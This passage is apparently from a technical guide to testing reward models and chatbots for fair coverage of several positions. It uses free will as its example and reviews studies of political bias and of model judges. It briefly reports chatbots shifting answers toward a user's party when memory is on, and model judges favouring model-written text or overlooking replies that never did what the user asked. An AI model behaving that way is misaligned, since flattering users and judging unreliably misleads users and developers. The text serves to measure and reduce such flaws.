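In the earlier example, adding a weaker libertarian essay put L ahead of C. Adding weaker essays can help even the least popular position in the same way. If the developer adds two weaker copies of N, and every annotator ranks them directly below the original, N's Borda score becomes 270, against 255 for C and 235 for L. N then gets the highest reward, although it loses to both rivals 65 to 35.

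Training is partly random, so the developer should first retrain on the original data with different starting values. If the order changes without any duplicates, the gaps were too small to rely on. A cheaper version of the test removes near-copies already in the data, so it needs no new labels.

### The three-way test

A reward model can fit every pair and still be wrong about first choices. To check, the developer asks people who didn't label the training data to pick the best of L, C and N, and compares their choices with the model's prediction.

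The standard reward model predicts first-choice shares of 34 percent for L, 45 percent for C and 21 percent for N. Suppose 100 new annotators split 40, 25 and 35, like the original group. A chi-square test squares the difference between each observed and predicted count, divides it by the predicted count and adds the results, which gives 19. If the prediction were correct, chance would produce a total above 6 only 5 percent of the time, so 100 labels are enough to reject this model. The same labels would also rule out the set of voting reward functions that matched all three pairs but ranked C first 60 percent of the time. A developer who wants a compromise can accept a model that fails this test.

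In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) converted rewards into shares in the same way to compare seven reward models with real survey answers. One of the datasets covered 493 questions and 60 demographic groups in the United States. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but they tended to match the same groups best, including people from the American South and people with less formal education. Prompting the models to take a particular group's perspective didn't remove the biases.

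Elle interprets the agreement between models as a shared bias, but small gaps between reward scores may be a simpler explanation. A reward model with small gaps predicts nearly equal shares for every answer, which fits any group whose opinions are evenly divided. In the free-will example, a model that gives all three essays the same reward assigns 8 percent of annotators to the wrong essay, while the trained model assigns 20 percent to the wrong one. Developers should therefore compare every three-way result with a prediction of equal shares. If the trained model is less accurate than that prediction, its rewards are misleading about first choices, even if they predict choices between pairs well.

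### The output test

Users see only the chatbot's answers, not the rewards, so the developer tests the answers too. After training, the developer collects several hundred answers to differently worded questions about free will, records which positions each one includes, and asks people who hold those positions whether the answer represents them. If every answer is supposed to cover all three positions and none of 300 omits one, the true omission rate is probably below 1 percent.

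Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, ran a test of this kind with 1,208 people in the United States. It covered 60 questions, some political and others personal or religious, such as "Is there life after death?" Each participant wrote short answers to three questions. For each question, they also rated eight language models' answers from 1 to 5 for how well they represented the participant's view, and voted on statements by other participants. The researchers used the votes to group people with similar opinions.

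An answer covers a group's viewpoint if the group rates the answer at least 4 on average. The score is the share of viewpoints covered, and a second version weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it. Suppose libertarians rate the survey S at 4.5 on average, compatibilists at 4.2 and people who deny free will at 3.1. S covers two of the three viewpoints, so its score is 0.67. Its weighted score is 0.65, because 65 of the 100 annotators hold those two viewpoints.

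The models did poorly by this standard, with an average score of 0.39, compared with 0.17 for covering exactly one viewpoint per question. Even taking the best answer for each viewpoint from all eight models gave 0.69. On gun control, participants' votes divided them into six groups. OpenAI's o4-mini satisfied two of the groups, which together contained 66 percent of participants, and the other seven models satisfied none.

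The number of viewpoints depends on the sorting method, which produced 19 viewpoints on firing government workers but only 3 on transgender rights. With about 60 participants per question, the average group had about eight members, so one or two unhappy raters could decide whether a viewpoint counted as covered. A developer who knows the positions in advance can avoid this problem by recruiting enough people who hold each one. High ratings don't show that an answer is balanced, since a libertarian may feel fully represented by a purely libertarian essay, so the developer also needs to check whether a single answer satisfies all the groups.

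The output test should also include users who reveal their views. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found that models cover fewer viewpoints when given a user's belief. Models may also get this information from earlier conversations. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 people asked ChatGPT about the US midterms, with its memory of past chats switched on and off. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. The effect was small, and the results are preliminary. On free will, the developer can ask each question four times, once with no information about the user's view and once each from a user who identifies as a libertarian, a compatibilist or someone who denies free will.

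### The developers' own tests

Anthropic and OpenAI have published tests of political bias that resemble parts of this procedure, though they test chatbots rather than reward models. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a swap test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in each pair make requests from opposing political perspectives, such as one asking for a case for Democratic healthcare policy and one asking for a case for Republican healthcare policy. A grader model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks whether the two answers are equally helpful, detailed and well supported.

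In Anthropic's test, Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed on 95 percent of prompt pairs and Sonnet 4.5 on 94 percent, compared with 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 percent for Grok 4, 89 percent for GPT-5 and 66 percent for Llama 4. But only 46 percent of Opus 4.1's answers acknowledged opposing views, and the other models did so less often. A chatbot can score well on even-handedness by writing equally good one-sided essays. The measure therefore suits a developer who wants users to choose the perspective, but a high score doesn't show that the chatbot gives a fair survey by default. Anthropic notes that the test mainly covers US politics and includes only one reply per conversation.

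A year later, newer versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku scored 99 percent for even-handedness, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site, found nothing published about how many prompt pairs were used, who or what graded them, or the margin of error. It tested two of the models on 36 pairs of its own, and an outside judge found them even-handed on 34 to 36, but 36 pairs are too few to distinguish 99 percent from 95.

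The test in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic worded in five ways, from charged liberal to charged conservative. The GPT-5 thinking model grades each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1. It checks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than earlier models, among which the worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. Bias was rare on neutral questions and moderate on emotionally charged ones, and charged liberal wording had the strongest effect.

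Even the sample answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity didn't score zero, so the scale is better for comparing models than for showing that one is unbiased. A developer adapting the test to free will could still ask each question in several tones, since a chatbot may stop surveying the positions calmly when a user writes that only fools believe in free will.

### Why two sides aren't enough

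A developer could adapt Anthropic's test by asking a chatbot for the best case that we have free will and the best case that we don't. A chatbot that writes two excellent essays would pass, even if every essay for free will is libertarian and compatibilism never appears. With three positions, the developer needs to test all three pairs, and with four positions there are six pairs to test.

Rating answers on a line between two extremes has a similar flaw. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses a judge that compares each answer with a left-wing and a right-wing example and gives balanced answers a 3 out of 5. If the examples were L and N, a one-sided compatibilist essay could also score about 3 and look balanced. The judge's separate score for helpfulness is worth copying, since it is meant to keep a model from doing well with noncommittal answers.

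Breaking a dispute into several questions can reveal a third position. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study that did this for Sweden, which has several parties in parliament. Researchers classified about 148,000 texts written by six models as for, against or neutral on 107 issues, then compared the results with each party's positions. No model consistently matched any party, though Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender. For free will, it is enough to ask whether we have it and whether it is compatible with determinism.

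Tests that force a chatbot to choose are also a poor guide to its normal behaviour. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports a study in which researchers told two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 US races without hedging. Grok picked the Republican in 92 percent of answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97 percent. But when the Algorithms+Elections Project had people ask ChatGPT for voting advice without this restriction, only 2 of 576 answers recommended a candidate. The setups differed, and OpenAI objected that the forced test used its developer interface rather than ChatGPT. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) points out that forced choices rule out a balanced answer. They may therefore reveal a lean without showing whether users will encounter it.

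### Options that nobody offered

A reward model that passes every test may still be limited by its candidate responses, because the best answer may not be among them. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, added two more options to each of 307 two-option moral dilemmas. One was a compromise that kept an important aim from each side, and the other reframed the conflict. For the nurse whose dying patient asks whether his son has forgiven him, a reframed option might be to offer to phone the son.

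Five people judged each dilemma, and in about 61 percent of cases the majority chose one of the added options. A developer who had shown them only the original two options would have learned which of those they preferred, but not that they usually wanted something else.

Language models can write compromise options. On 100 test cases, GPT-5's compromises won 58 percent of their comparisons with those from other sources, while compromises by people with graduate-level education won 29 percent. GPT-5's compromises won less often on feasibility than those of two other models, so someone should check that the proposals would work.

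The method is less useful for disputes about what is true. A compromise about what the nurse should do can give both sides part of what they want, but no compromise can make libertarianism and compatibilism both true. For free will, a language model is more useful for suggesting positions the developer forgot, such as the view that the question is confused.

### Can a model judge replace annotators?

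Collecting new human labels for every test is expensive, so developers may want to use a language model as the judge. The same study's results on moral dilemmas are a reason for caution. People preferred an added option about equally often whether a person or GPT-5 had written it (60 and 62 percent of dilemmas). Fifteen language models chose the added options 41 percent of the time when people had written them and 82 percent when GPT-5 had. The two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas, which may explain part of the gap, but the human results didn't show a similar difference. If a language model writes some of the essays on free will and people write the rest, a model judge may favour the model-written essays regardless of the position they take.

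Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict how well participants would feel represented on the 15 political questions. The model was given each participant's written view and their ratings of other answers. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average on the five-point scale. Using the participant's average rating of the other seven answers as the prediction gave an error of 0.70, so the model was only slightly more accurate.

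Poole-Dayan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the human scores and the judge's scores for the eight models. But they replaced the human ratings for only one model at a time, so seven of the eight scores in each comparison were still human. Ranking all eight models by the judge's predictions gives a correlation of only 0.26 with the human ranking. The main reason is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the judge ranked first and people ranked seventh. Without it, the correlation is 0.68. They recommend using the judge to narrow down candidates before a human study, but a judge this unreliable could discard the best one.

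High agreement between two model judges doesn't show that they agree with people, because both can miss the same problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent between human graders in a similar test. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes cases where GPT-5 rated a pair as even-handed although one response was neutral in tone and never did what the user asked.

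*PERSPECTRA* (2026) found that language models overestimate the number of viewpoints in a text and misread passages that concede a point to the other side. A judge model could therefore count "compatibilists are right that we deliberate" in a libertarian essay as a defence of compatibilism. Giving the judge a fixed list of defined positions should reduce the overcounting.

Model judges are reasonable for repeated checks that a person can verify, such as whether an answer mentions all three positions. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends validating them against people, particularly for viewpoints the judge may not know well. This means having annotators check a sample for each position and reporting agreement by position, since a judge that is right 90 percent of the time overall may be wrong about most defences of an uncommon view. Libertarians should make the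 final decision on whether a survey treats them fairly.

When a test fails, these are the likeliest causes:

| Test | Sign of failure | Likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | A gap between positions that the target doesn't call for | Annotators' opinions, the base model, or essays of unequal quality |
| Good against flawed essay | A small margin for one position only | Too few good examples of that position in training |
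| Duplicate | The original essays change order | Pairwise wins over weaker copies |
| Three-way | Predicted first choices don't match fresh labels | One score per essay, or training on anonymous pairs |
| Output, counting positions | A position is missing | A low β, or a base model that rarely defends it |
| Output, asking holders | One group feels misrepresented | Annotators rewarded vague or flattering surveys |
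| Output, user's belief revealed | Fewer positions appear | Annotators rewarded agreement with the user |
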